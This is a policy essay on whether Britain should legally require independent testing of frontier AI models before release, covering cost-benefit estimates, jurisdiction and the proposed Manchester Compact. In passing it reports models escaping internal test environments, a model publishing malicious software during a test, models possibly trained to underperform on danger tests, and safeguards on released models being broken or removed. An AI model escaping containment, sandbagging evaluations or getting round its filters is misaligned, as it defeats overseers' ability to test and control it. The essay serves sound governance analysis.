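The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024, that in most cases nobody can tell whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. One of their examples was a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a malicious link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the harm comes from the web page behind the link, which the model isn't shown. To reliably stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails. Biology poses a similar problem, because honest researchers ask most of the same questions as would-be attackers.

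If they are right, an official who certifies a model is examining the wrong thing, and society should put its main defences where attacks arrive, with tools such as email scanners. A later essay by the same two writers, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, adds better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and more help for hospitals and schools with weak computer security. Restrictions on the model also make it less useful to honest users. Londoño's *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) reports that when Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after the June shutdown, new guardrails limited what it could do and switched users to weaker models more often.

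The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the place where people use it, so a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) make a similar distinction in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its setting, such as the roads and weather a self-driving car will face. Work on frontier models also covers dangers that have no particular setting, such as a model's ability to evade human control, and regulators of hospitals or cars are unlikely to look for these.

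The phishing example is also weaker now that models act as agents. It depends on a person supplying the malicious part, but during a test in 2026, Mythos 5 did that part itself when it published malicious software. Narayanan and Kapoor limited their claim mainly to misuse by people and thought it applied less strongly to accidents.

They still saw a use for testing. They wanted red teams to give early warning of what attackers can now do, rather than ask whether someone could misuse a model, because the answer to that is always yes. They wanted outsiders to lead this work because a developer is better off not knowing that its model can automate an attack. If it found out, it might have no way to prevent the attack, and would then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway. This reasoning is close to an argument for requiring developers to give outside testers access to their models.

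### A pass could mislead the public and excuse the developer

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) argues that official certification would provide "at most a false sense of security". Unlike a drug, whose chemistry is fixed, a language model can respond in unexpected ways to an almost endless range of requests. Developers with full access to their own models still cannot predict or eliminate all their errors, so a government programme is unlikely to do better. The limits of testing described earlier support this argument.

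Passing a mandatory assessment might also make a developer feel less responsible for its model. The company may stop looking for faults, and if something goes wrong, it may tell a court that the government approved the product. Narayanan and Kapoor think people like the idea of a safe model partly because it would make blame simple, with companies liable only if their safety guarantees failed.

How far approval protects a company depends on the statute. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled, in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, that federal approval of a medical device blocked a patient's state-law claims that the device was unsafe. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a patient who had lost part of an arm keep the damages she had won from a drug company, although the federal regulator had approved the drug's label. The device statute had a clause overriding state requirements, but the drug statute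 had no such clause for prescription drugs.

A legislature can therefore require tests without giving developers this defence. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's view that, in American law, "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". A statute could also forbid developers to advertise their results as safety certificates. Some customers would still treat a launch that followed a government test as an endorsement. But many people probably already assume that somebody has checked an AI model sold by a famous company, although Britain does not require anyone to do so.

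### Companies may tell a regulator less

AISI's best work has depended on companies volunteering more than a statute would probably require, as OpenAI did with its unreleased safeguards. Under a legal duty, a company might send the required documents through its lawyers and share nothing else. An engineer who would happily mention a strange result to a fellow scientist may hesitate if the scientist's employer can fine the company.

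Some evidence supports this fear. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. Castro describes CAISI as a collaborator and the EU as an adversary. Even the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which wants legislation, said the country must protect this voluntary cooperation.

Kevin Frazier and Dean Ball proposed a voluntary alternative in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026). Developers could share models with materially new abilities with CAISI, and the US cyber security agency could then pay for public bodies and companies to take precautions. Frazier and Ball suggested that developers would also benefit, because they might avoid a public backlash and stricter rules later.

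American pilots must follow many rules, but since 1976 they have also been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not license them. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does license them, generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it promptly. Companies could likewise have a legal duty to provide access and still talk frankly to AISI, if a different body handled enforcement. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, since a company might still worry about what AISI would pass on.

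### Who can afford the rules, and who decides

An assessment takes up a much larger share of a small company's revenue than of a big one's. A £5 million assessment would cost a company with revenue of £10 billion 0.05% of it, but a company with £50 million would spend 10%. Lyons warns that licensing can therefore keep start-ups out. Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023. Lyons doesn't doubt that Altman was sincere about the risks, but quotes the economist Harold Demsetz's quip that utilities had often sought regulation because of "the inconvenience of competition".

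Lawmakers can exempt small companies from the main duties, as California did. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) goes further and argues that the law should apply to large developers as companies, not to particular models or uses. Either approach would miss a small company with a dangerous model. The government could close that gap by paying for the tests, as British taxpayers already do at AISI.

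Requiring approval would be hardest on developers of open-weight models, who cannot promise to monitor their users or withdraw a faulty version. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments could stop dangerous abilities from spreading only by requiring licences and restricting open models, and that governments would demand more as AI improved. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later relaxed those rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

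The same authors' idea of "marginal risk" could limit the burden. Assessors would compare a new model with what people can already get, so an open model no better at hacking than those already available for download would need little scrutiny. In 2024 they cited research in which they and others found that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws. Two years later, that finding is poor evidence about a model as capable as Mythos.

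Another worry is that officials would have discretion over releases. Castro argues that once a company needs permission to release a model, technical decisions inevitably become political. For instance, Anthropic would have been in a much weaker position during its dispute with the US Department of War in early 2026 if the government could have delayed all its new models.

Londoño shares this dislike of licensing but thinks Washington's informal system may be worse. In the summer of 2026 the White House forced Fable 5 off the market and reportedly asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Nobody outside knew what had made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. A drug regulator at least has to follow an established process and give technical reasons that a company can challenge. Londoño therefore wants Congress to define and limit the government's powers. Londoño's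 comparison helps supporters of a mandate, because it suggests that officials without a formal power to stop a release may find informal ways to do so.

### Release is the wrong checkpoint

By the time a company releases a model, its own staff may have spent months using it to write code, run experiments and build the next model. A law that applies only at release does not cover this internal use. Korzekwa (2023) made an early version of this objection in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, arguing that many proposals fail to address the technical and strategic realities of creating powerful AI safely.

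The events of 2026 made the objection much stronger. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among the companies whose models had escaped internal test environments that summer. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports Altman's statement that the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. The attack involved a research prototype, which no release rule would have covered.

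Companies can restrict internal use, though. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for a law that would put evaluators inside companies and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei wants compulsory risk assessments for internal training runs as well, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

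Most people who raise this objection therefore want regulation to start earlier, but they do not show that a check at release is useless. A model's risks change when millions of members of the public gain access to it, and an assessment of how employees use it cannot show whether its filters will stop criminals from misusing it.

### Developers already hold models back

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It gave access to a small group of organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Amazon's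 cloud business offered the model only to customers on an approved list. Priority went to maintainers of open-source software and companies whose software is critical to the internet, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

Lyons sees this as proof that no government mandate was needed. Anthropic found the danger in its own tests and acted on it, because developers know their models best and have commercial and reputational reasons to be careful when the stakes are high. Lawsuits would strengthen those reasons.

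Anthropic held back again in the autumn. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse filters, which it had found were not good enough for more capable models. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying the company had accepted "costly delays" to release and internal use. According to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, although no particular incident had prompted this.

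Investors did not seem to mind, as Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading in a company that had been listed for 11 days proves little, but it is not evidence that caution ruins a business.

These decisions are good evidence that a developer can act responsibly without a law. But Anthropic chose the standard, the partners and when each restriction would end. Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added guardrails, to the public. The timing may have been right, but no law required anyone outside the company to agree. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) notes that Mythos first went to large companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, while the EU's cyber security agency spent weeks asking for access.

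In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. Amodei does not treat the company's restraint as a substitute for law either. Ortutay quotes his call for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license.

### If a competitor does not hold back

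One company's restraint keeps a dangerous ability from the public only until another company releases a similar model. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and it did about as well in AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5's filters made it harder to misuse, but AISI had already broken an earlier version of them.

Open-weight developers release comparable models some months later, and users can remove those models' refusals. Anthropic's restraint therefore gave defenders some months to prepare, but not permanent protection. In CEPS's most optimistic scenario, defenders use the interval to repair their systems. In its most pessimistic one, an open model equivalent to Mythos appears within 18 months, while the rules are still designed for a slower pace of change.

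A voluntary pause is also weakest when a competitor has the most to gain by ignoring it. Anthropic made this point in June, saying that training runs are easy to hide and "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever carries on could take the lead (Quartz (2026)).

### What a 30-day wait would cost

The remaining objection is that delay can also harm people. Suppose a new model would have found a flaw in a hospital's software this week, but the law delays its release and criminals find the flaw first, with nobody likely to blame the law. The economist Sam Peltzman made a similar argument about medicines in 1973, estimating that stricter American approval rules had more than halved the number of new drugs without doing much to keep out ineffective ones. Castro notes that AI developers work in cycles of months, while safety reviews of new aircraft in the US take five to nine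 years.

History supports the claim that defenders benefit from new tools. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated programs have for years been better than people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these programs, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they test.

A mandatory rule could delay defenders' access to a model unless its wording lets them use the model before the public does, as Anthropic did with Mythos. In the American executive order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so a compulsory version could make hospitals and software companies wait along with everyone else.

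A delay is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than the benefit it postpones. Suppose the law delays the release of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, by 30 days so that an outside team can test it. The figures here are invented.

- The wait costs customers £40 million in lost benefits, and leads to £20 million of damage from break-ins that defenders could have prevented with Heron. The total cost is £60 million.
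- There is a 5% chance that Heron has a serious fault that would lead to a major attack.
- If the fault exists, there is a 40% chance that the team finds it and the developer repairs it in time.
- The attack would cost £5 billion.

The chance of catching a serious fault is 5% × 40%, or 2%. The expected harm avoided is 2% of £5 billion, or £100 million, so the wait is worth £40 million more than it costs. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

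| Assumption changed | Expected harm avoided | Cost of delay | Net value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £100 million | £60 million | +£40 million |
| Defenders get Heron at once | £100 million | £40 million | +£60 million |
| The team catches 20% of faults, not 40% | £50 million | £60 million | −£10 million |
| A rival's model would cause half the harm anyway | £50 million | £60 million | −£10 million |
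| Delay costs twice as much | £100 million | £120 million | −£20 million |
| The attack would cost £500 million | £10 million | £60 million | −£50 million |
| The attack would cost £50 billion | £1 billion | £60 million | +£940 million |

Several of these changes reverse the answer, but the size of the harm matters most because it is the most uncertain. A developer could probably estimate the cost of delay to within a factor of two or three, while estimates of the cost of the worst attack could easily differ by a factor of 100. With the other figures unchanged, the wait is justified if the attack would cost more than £3 billion. If the attack would cost £500 million, the wait would not be justified even if the team caught every fault. If it would cost £50 billion, the team would need to catch only about one fault in 40 to justify the wait.

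A legislature can affect the chance of catching the fault, though it cannot choose how harmful an attack would be. If nobody tests Heron during the 30 days, or the developer ignores the testers' findings, that chance falls to zero. The wait then costs £60 million and achieves nothing, unless water companies and others use the time to prepare.

Whether a mandate is worthwhile also depends on which models it covers. Suppose a developer makes ten releases: Heron and nine minor updates. For each update, there is only a 0.1% chance that testing would catch a serious fault. Requiring all ten releases to wait would cost £600 million and avoid £145 million of expected harm, while requiring only Heron to wait would cost £60 million and avoid £100 million.

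### Which duties these objections rule out

Two of the objections apply to almost any duty. Every rule has some fixed cost, and companies may become less candid once the law specifies what they must hand over. A duty would also be unnecessary if developers could be relied on to hold back dangerous models, but one company's good record does not show that its competitors can be relied on.

The arguments about context, false reassurance and official discretion mainly count against an approval requirement, because they concern an official declaring a model acceptable, which an access duty doesn't require. The objections about delay and internal use apply mostly to badly drafted rules, such as one that delays every minor update or ignores how a company uses its models internally.

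The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an American proposal that avoids many of the objections to requiring approval. CAISI would have to evaluate models before release, but it could not block them, and developers could release them if it missed its deadline. The institute warns that such a rule's effectiveness would be limited by CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release.

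## Could the UK impose a requirement on its own?

Any British rule would have to apply to companies that build most of their models abroad. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made this his main objection on 6 December 2026, when he told the BBC programme *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thought no country could pass such a law by itself, and that he feared Britain might legislate and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports that he also said dealing with the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law.

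Reynolds was making two claims. The first is that a British law would have nobody to regulate, because frontier AI is largely a contest between the US and China. The second is that developers might respond to a law by keeping their newest models out of Britain.

The two claims are in tension, because a company that could ignore a British law would have no reason to withhold a model because of it. They are consistent if Reynolds meant that Britain can influence what companies sell in Britain but not what they build or sell elsewhere. That is largely true, and a good argument against Britain trying to slow the AI race. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) describes him as objecting to legislation designed to restrict the pace of development. But a testing duty has a more modest aim, and could work even if it didn't slow AI companies in California.

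### Would developers keep their models out of Britain?

The best evidence on access is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The researchers collected 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They counted a release as delayed in Britain if the model was available in the US first.

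| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that came late or never | 7% | 11% |
| Meta's releases that came late or never | About 15% | About 26% |
| Wait for the top-ranked model | None | 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus |

Seven per cent of 375 is about 26 releases in eight years. The ranking in the last row comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. British users never had to wait for the top-ranked model. The EU's 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus affected only the consumer website, since European companies could use the model through the paid interface on the same day as American ones.

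The researchers found 68 cases of delay or non-release across the two markets and used public sources to look for the main cause of each. They tentatively attributed 56 (82%) to regulation. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

Data protection law, especially the rules on training a model with personal data, was the main regulatory barrier to releasing frontier AI in Europe. Products that handled images, audio or live video had more trouble than text products. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) emphasises that researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any releases.

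The researchers attribute the EU's additional delays to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how data protection law applied to language models. The wording of the law cannot explain the difference, because Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws. This suggests that a clear rule and a predictable regulator would reduce the risk of delay if Britain required testing.

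Delays also became rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026, the researchers found no publicly released model that reached either market late. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, reports that John Lidiard, one of the researchers, still thinks policymakers should consider possible delays when designing AI rules. That advice is sensible, but it is a much weaker claim than that a testing law would cut Britain off from new models.

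### Why the study cannot settle the question

Neither Britain nor the EU required approval for frontier models, so the study could not measure the effect of such a requirement. The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the data, and the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

A compulsory wait would also delay releases by design. If Britain made developers wait 30 days and the US did not, every model covered by the rule would reach British customers 30 days later than American ones, unless the developer also delayed its American launch. The 7% figure does not show how many developers would do that. If they delayed their launches everywhere, the study would record no British delay, because it compares Britain only with the US.

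The study also gives a minor update the same weight as a major new model, and it leaves out developers such as xAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies. Its attributions depend partly on what companies chose to say publicly, and a company with an unfinished product has some reason to blame a regulator.

The study's main figures cover public releases, but developers increasingly offer their most dangerous models only to selected customers. The researchers cite Claude Mythos, GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind as examples from 2026. If a British hospital were not given access to one of these models, the figures would not include that as a delay.

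China's experience is a poor guide to what would happen in Britain. China requires approval before release, and neither ChatGPT nor Claude is officially available there, but censorship and hostility between the Chinese and US governments would probably keep them out even without that requirement.

### Delay is more likely than withdrawal

Two disputes give a better idea of how a company responds to strong pressure from one government. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, improved its privacy notices and age checks, and restored the service about four weeks later. In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud backups from British customers after the British government secretly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data. Apple continued to sell phones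 in Britain.

Italy wanted changes that OpenAI could make without making ChatGPT worse for users elsewhere. Apple thought that a way into its encryption would weaken the product for every customer. Requiring developers to let AISI test a model for three weeks would be much closer to the Italian case, especially as the leading American developers already do something similar voluntarily. Ordering them to remove an ability from a model worldwide would be closer to the Apple case.

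Developers would also have a financial reason to comply rather than leave. Suppose a developer earns £500 million a year in Britain, and a 30-day wait for a new model costs it a tenth of its British revenue for that period because some customers go elsewhere. Each wait would cost it about £4 million. Five waits a year would cost about £20 million, while leaving would cost £500 million. These figures are invented, but the cost of complying would have to be many times higher before leaving made commercial sense. The developer's easiest response would be to launch in America on time and in Britain a month later.

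A month's delay could still hurt, particularly if British companies needed the model to repair their software. But this is a smaller loss than the one Reynolds described, and Parliament would set the length of the delay.

### Washington can cut off access too

The US government threatens British access more than the developers' own commercial choices do. The study concluded that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier than European regulation, and the events of 2026 support this. Britain had no testing law when Washington forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June, or when it interrupted AISI's access in September, so avoiding one had not protected the country.

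A British law might also annoy the US government. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. That December the US paused a technology agreement with Britain during a wider trade dispute. The US could respond to a testing law in a similar way, and that could harm Britain more than any developer's decision to launch late.

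Constantin, citing a *Guardian* report, writes that British officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if the UK set up a new regulator. A legal duty to provide access would give the companies a reason to keep cooperating, but if British and American demands conflicted, they would almost certainly obey the US government.

### What a British rule could reach

Parliament can make rules for any company that sells to people in the UK, wherever it built the product. Data protection and online safety law already cover foreign companies in this way. Companies in the study delayed launches over data protection rules, which is evidence that they do not feel free to ignore such laws.

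In April 2023 the UK's competition regulator blocked Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. Both companies were American, and the EU approved the deal the following month. Microsoft complained, then restructured the deal to satisfy the British regulator and completed it in October. The case gives some support to the view that Britain can act alone, but the regulator had leverage because Microsoft could not easily leave Britain out of the purchase. A testing authority would lack that leverage, since a developer can launch a model everywhere else.

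The UK could most easily enforce a requirement against companies with assets or operations in the country. A court can order a British subsidiary to pay a fine. Collecting a fine from an American company with no British assets is much harder, because American courts generally do not enforce other countries' penalties. Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for failing to answer a request for information. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court.

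It can take years just to establish that British law applies to a foreign company. The data protection regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, £7.5 million in May 2022. Clearview won its first appeal on jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal ruled in the regulator's favour only in October 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have far more British business to protect than Clearview, so they are less likely to contest jurisdiction.

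Parliament could also impose a requirement through cloud hosts. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer their own and other developers' models from data centres in Britain. Parliament could ban them from offering a model from those data centres unless its developer had let AISI test it. The ban could extend to open-weight models that the hosts run for customers. Some customers would switch to servers in Ireland or the Netherlands, but organisations that must keep their data in the UK could not.

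The government could also refuse to buy untested models. This would require a change in purchasing policy but probably not an act of Parliament. British public bodies spend around £400 billion a year on goods and services. Only a small part of that goes on AI, but hospitals, tax offices and the armed forces are valuable customers. A purchasing rule would not affect what developers sold to other customers, and a developer with no interest in government work could ignore it.

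**Staff and offices** give Britain more influence than Reynolds suggests. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there too. Parliament could impose duties on work done in those offices, including work on unreleased models, and could make senior managers personally liable for lying to AISI. Companies could escape this power more easily than any other, by moving the work to another country. A government that wants to attract AI researchers to Britain would also have to use it sparingly.

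A few weeks earlier, ministers had themselves proposed a law with some reach abroad. Smith read their October clause on AI agents as covering AI companies anywhere in the world. That reading may be too broad, but the clause is hard to reconcile with the idea that Britain has no one to regulate.

### What it could not reach

Open-weight models are the main gap in a UK-only requirement. CEPS (2026) notes that they come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese laboratories and are distributed through US-based platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Britain could order internet providers to block those platforms. But this would also cut off thousands of harmless models and tools, and people could get round the block with a virtual private network, which makes their traffic appear to come from another country.

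People can also share the files without any platform. In February 2023 Meta offered its model LLaMA only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted the weights on 4chan as a file-sharing download, and Meta could not get them back.

In January 2025 Italy's data protection regulator ordered the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after they told it that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download DeepSeek's weights and run the model themselves.

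A British ban on untested open weights would have a similar effect. Universities, banks and software companies would mostly obey it, while criminals would download the model anyway. The ban could still lead the developer to submit the model to AISI before publishing it, if the developer wanted British business customers badly enough.

A rule about British releases would also give little protection against people who use a model abroad. Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, launches it in America on Monday but has to wait 30 days before selling it in Britain. On Tuesday a criminal in another country uses Heron to attack a British water company. The rule does not prevent the attack, but it does stop the company from using Heron to find its own weak points until the 30 days are up.

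Parliament could avoid that result by allowing a model to be sold in Britain only if AISI had tested it before its first release anywhere. AISI could then warn water companies before the American launch. But this British requirement would affect the developer's launch everywhere, so the developer would be more likely to withhold the model from Britain or complain to Washington. For the same reason, Britain could not expect a sales ban to control training runs or internal deployment in California.

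### The Manchester Compact

The government's alternative is an agreement through the G20, whose members are 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Andy Burnham first proposed one in September 2026. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact and told MPs that the opening conversation would lead into Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

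*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

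The government has not yet turned these aims into rules. It has not said which models the compact would cover, who would choose the independent experts or what would happen to a developer that refused them access. The third guardrail does not specify that the check should come before release. A compact that only repeated these four points would allow a developer to release an untested model.

AISI was due to publish proposals for international standards within days, before the G20 leaders met in Miami on 14 and 15 December (dates from Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit*, 2026). Burnham also offered AISI's help to other countries and to developers that wanted independent evaluations. The government hopes to reach agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

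A clear advantage of the G20 over British law is that the US and China are both members. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so either country could weaken the text or sign it and do nothing.

The American position looked unpromising in the autumn. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House official who said Washington would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. The compact could perhaps get round this by relying on existing bodies, such as AISI and CAISI. In the exchange that Byrne published, Burnham also took care to call his proposals guardrails, "to use President Trump's phrase".

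The timetable is slow compared with the technology. AISI estimated in May that the length of cyber task a model can complete unaided was doubling every five months. At that rate, it would grow about fivefold in the 12 months between Burnham's announcement and the G20 summit. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had learned of more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

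### Can Britain legislate and negotiate at the same time?

Burnham thinks agreement on common principles should come before a British AI bill, and the government has set no date for the bill. But he acknowledged that countries might have to introduce some safeguards before the 2027 summit. He was more open to a domestic law than Reynolds was the following week. So was Narayan, who ruled out no options in a September letter.

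Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, Constantin reports. This claim is narrower than the one Reynolds rejected, because it concerns the British market, where Parliament's authority is clear, and does not depend on Britain slowing anyone down elsewhere. The committee's report does not treat domestic law and diplomacy as alternatives. It identifies ten gaps in British law and also has a chapter on the country's international leadership, which it calls "a window of opportunity".

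The blogger oliritchie argues that most frontier developers have already accepted much of what a law would need, in the commitments they made at Seoul in 2024. A British statute could start from those commitments and add compulsory testing. Companies would find it awkward to leave Britain over a duty to do what they had already promised. They could reasonably object to anything new, such as a fixed waiting period or an official's power to refuse release.

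The companies may be less hostile to regulation than Reynolds implied. Burnham told Byrne that people in the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, had been saying that "intervention is needed". He spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before announcing the compact. Amodei has publicly called for mandatory testing, though in an American law. A developer that wants one strict rule at home could still worry about having to follow 20 different ones abroad, so Britain has good reason to copy existing requirements where it can.

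Acting first could also make the negotiations harder. The US might see a new British regulator as the kind of oversight body it wanted the G20 to avoid, and Britain would find it harder to present itself as a neutral mediator while defending its own law. If negotiators then agreed on different tests for the compact, Parliament might have to amend the law within a year.

The history of bribery law suggests that a country can go first, but others may take a long time to follow. In 1977 the US made it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials. American businesses complained for years that they were losing contracts to rivals whose governments had no such law. The US pressed other rich countries to adopt similar rules, and they signed a convention against foreign bribery in 1997. Britain was one of them, but did not replace its outdated bribery laws until 2010. The US also had a far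 larger economy, and far more influence over its allies, than Britain has now.

Britain's delay after 1997 could be repeated with the Manchester Compact. An international promise does not bind a company until each country puts it into law, so Britain would probably need a statute even if the G20 agreed to everything Burnham wanted. If ministers began drafting only after the summit in November 2027, the new duties would be unlikely to take effect before late 2028.

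## What would a workable UK rule contain?

The main British proposals for a testing law would all end AISI's reliance on goodwill for access to models, but they would give the state very different powers. A bill also has to settle practical details, such as when an update counts as a new model and what happens if officials miss a deadline.

### What the British proposals would require

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made recommendations on each of the ten gaps it found, including access to models, evidence before release and a power to halt deployment. It did not expect any single measure to be enough, and listed five approaches that might all be necessary, including criminal penalties for misuse, an international convention and a "statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm".

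The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 gives British employers a general duty to protect workers and the public as far as is "reasonably practicable". An employer accused of breaking it has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A similar duty on AI developers could cover dangers that nobody had listed in advance, without officials having to examine every model. But unlike a release rule, it would not stop a developer from releasing an untested model and finding out years later whether a court thought it had done enough.

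In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for public release and intervene when it identified harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute wrote in 2024 that a testing regime is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers".

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative backbench peer, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in 2023 and again in 2025. It would create an AI Authority and require businesses to open their AI systems to auditors accredited by the authority. The duty would apply to any business that develops, deploys or uses AI, from a hairdresser with a booking chatbot to OpenAI, and would not be tied to a model's release. When peers debated an AI regulation bill on 4 June 2026, one speaker complained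 that waiting had produced "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Campaigners have made simpler demands. ControlAI wants to turn AISI into the regulator, while oliritchie would make the Seoul commitments enforceable and add compulsory tests. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts that Britain may eventually need a frontier regulator. Because safety standards are still immature, it discusses leaving the regulator to a later bill and giving ministers interim powers.

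| Proposal | Key wording | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| Commons committee, 2026 | Remedies for the "lack of statutory powers for model access" and for missing safety evidence | Submission and access duties, plus a power to halt deployment |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2026 | A regulator able to set conditions for release | Access duty, and an approval requirement if a developer must satisfy the regulator first |
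| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024 | Powers to "block the release of models or products that appear too unsafe" | Approval requirement |
| Holmes bill | Accredited outsiders may "audit its processes and systems" | Access duty, with no link to release |
| ControlAI | Authority to "regulate, oversee, and enforce safety standards" | At least a testing duty, and possibly more, depending on the standards |
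| oliritchie | "Mandatory pre-deployment testing" | Testing duty |

The Joint Committee on Human Rights instead wanted responsibility for preventing harm to fall on whoever is best able to prevent it, which would often be the developer. That would make developers more careful, but it does not belong on any rung because it concerns who is accountable for the harm.

### Which models to cover

A threshold based on computing power goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, and a model could have it while falling well below a 10²⁶ threshold. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, or make a released model more capable without further training by letting it use more computing for each answer.

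ControlAI would combine computing thresholds with benchmarks of general intelligence. A general benchmark could still miss a specialised model that is excellent at virology but mediocre at most other things. Tests of specific dangers are better, but a developer could train its model to do badly on them. It could also train on leaked questions, which would make the scores meaningless. The regulator would therefore have to keep most of its questions secret, replace them regularly and sometimes retrain a model to bring out a hidden ability.

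The number of users is the weakest measure for this purpose. The EU uses it for online platforms, which take on extra duties when they reach 45 million monthly users. But a model has no users before release, and nobody can count the people who run downloaded copies. The measure would also have missed Mythos 5.1, a hacking model that Anthropic offered only to approved organisations.

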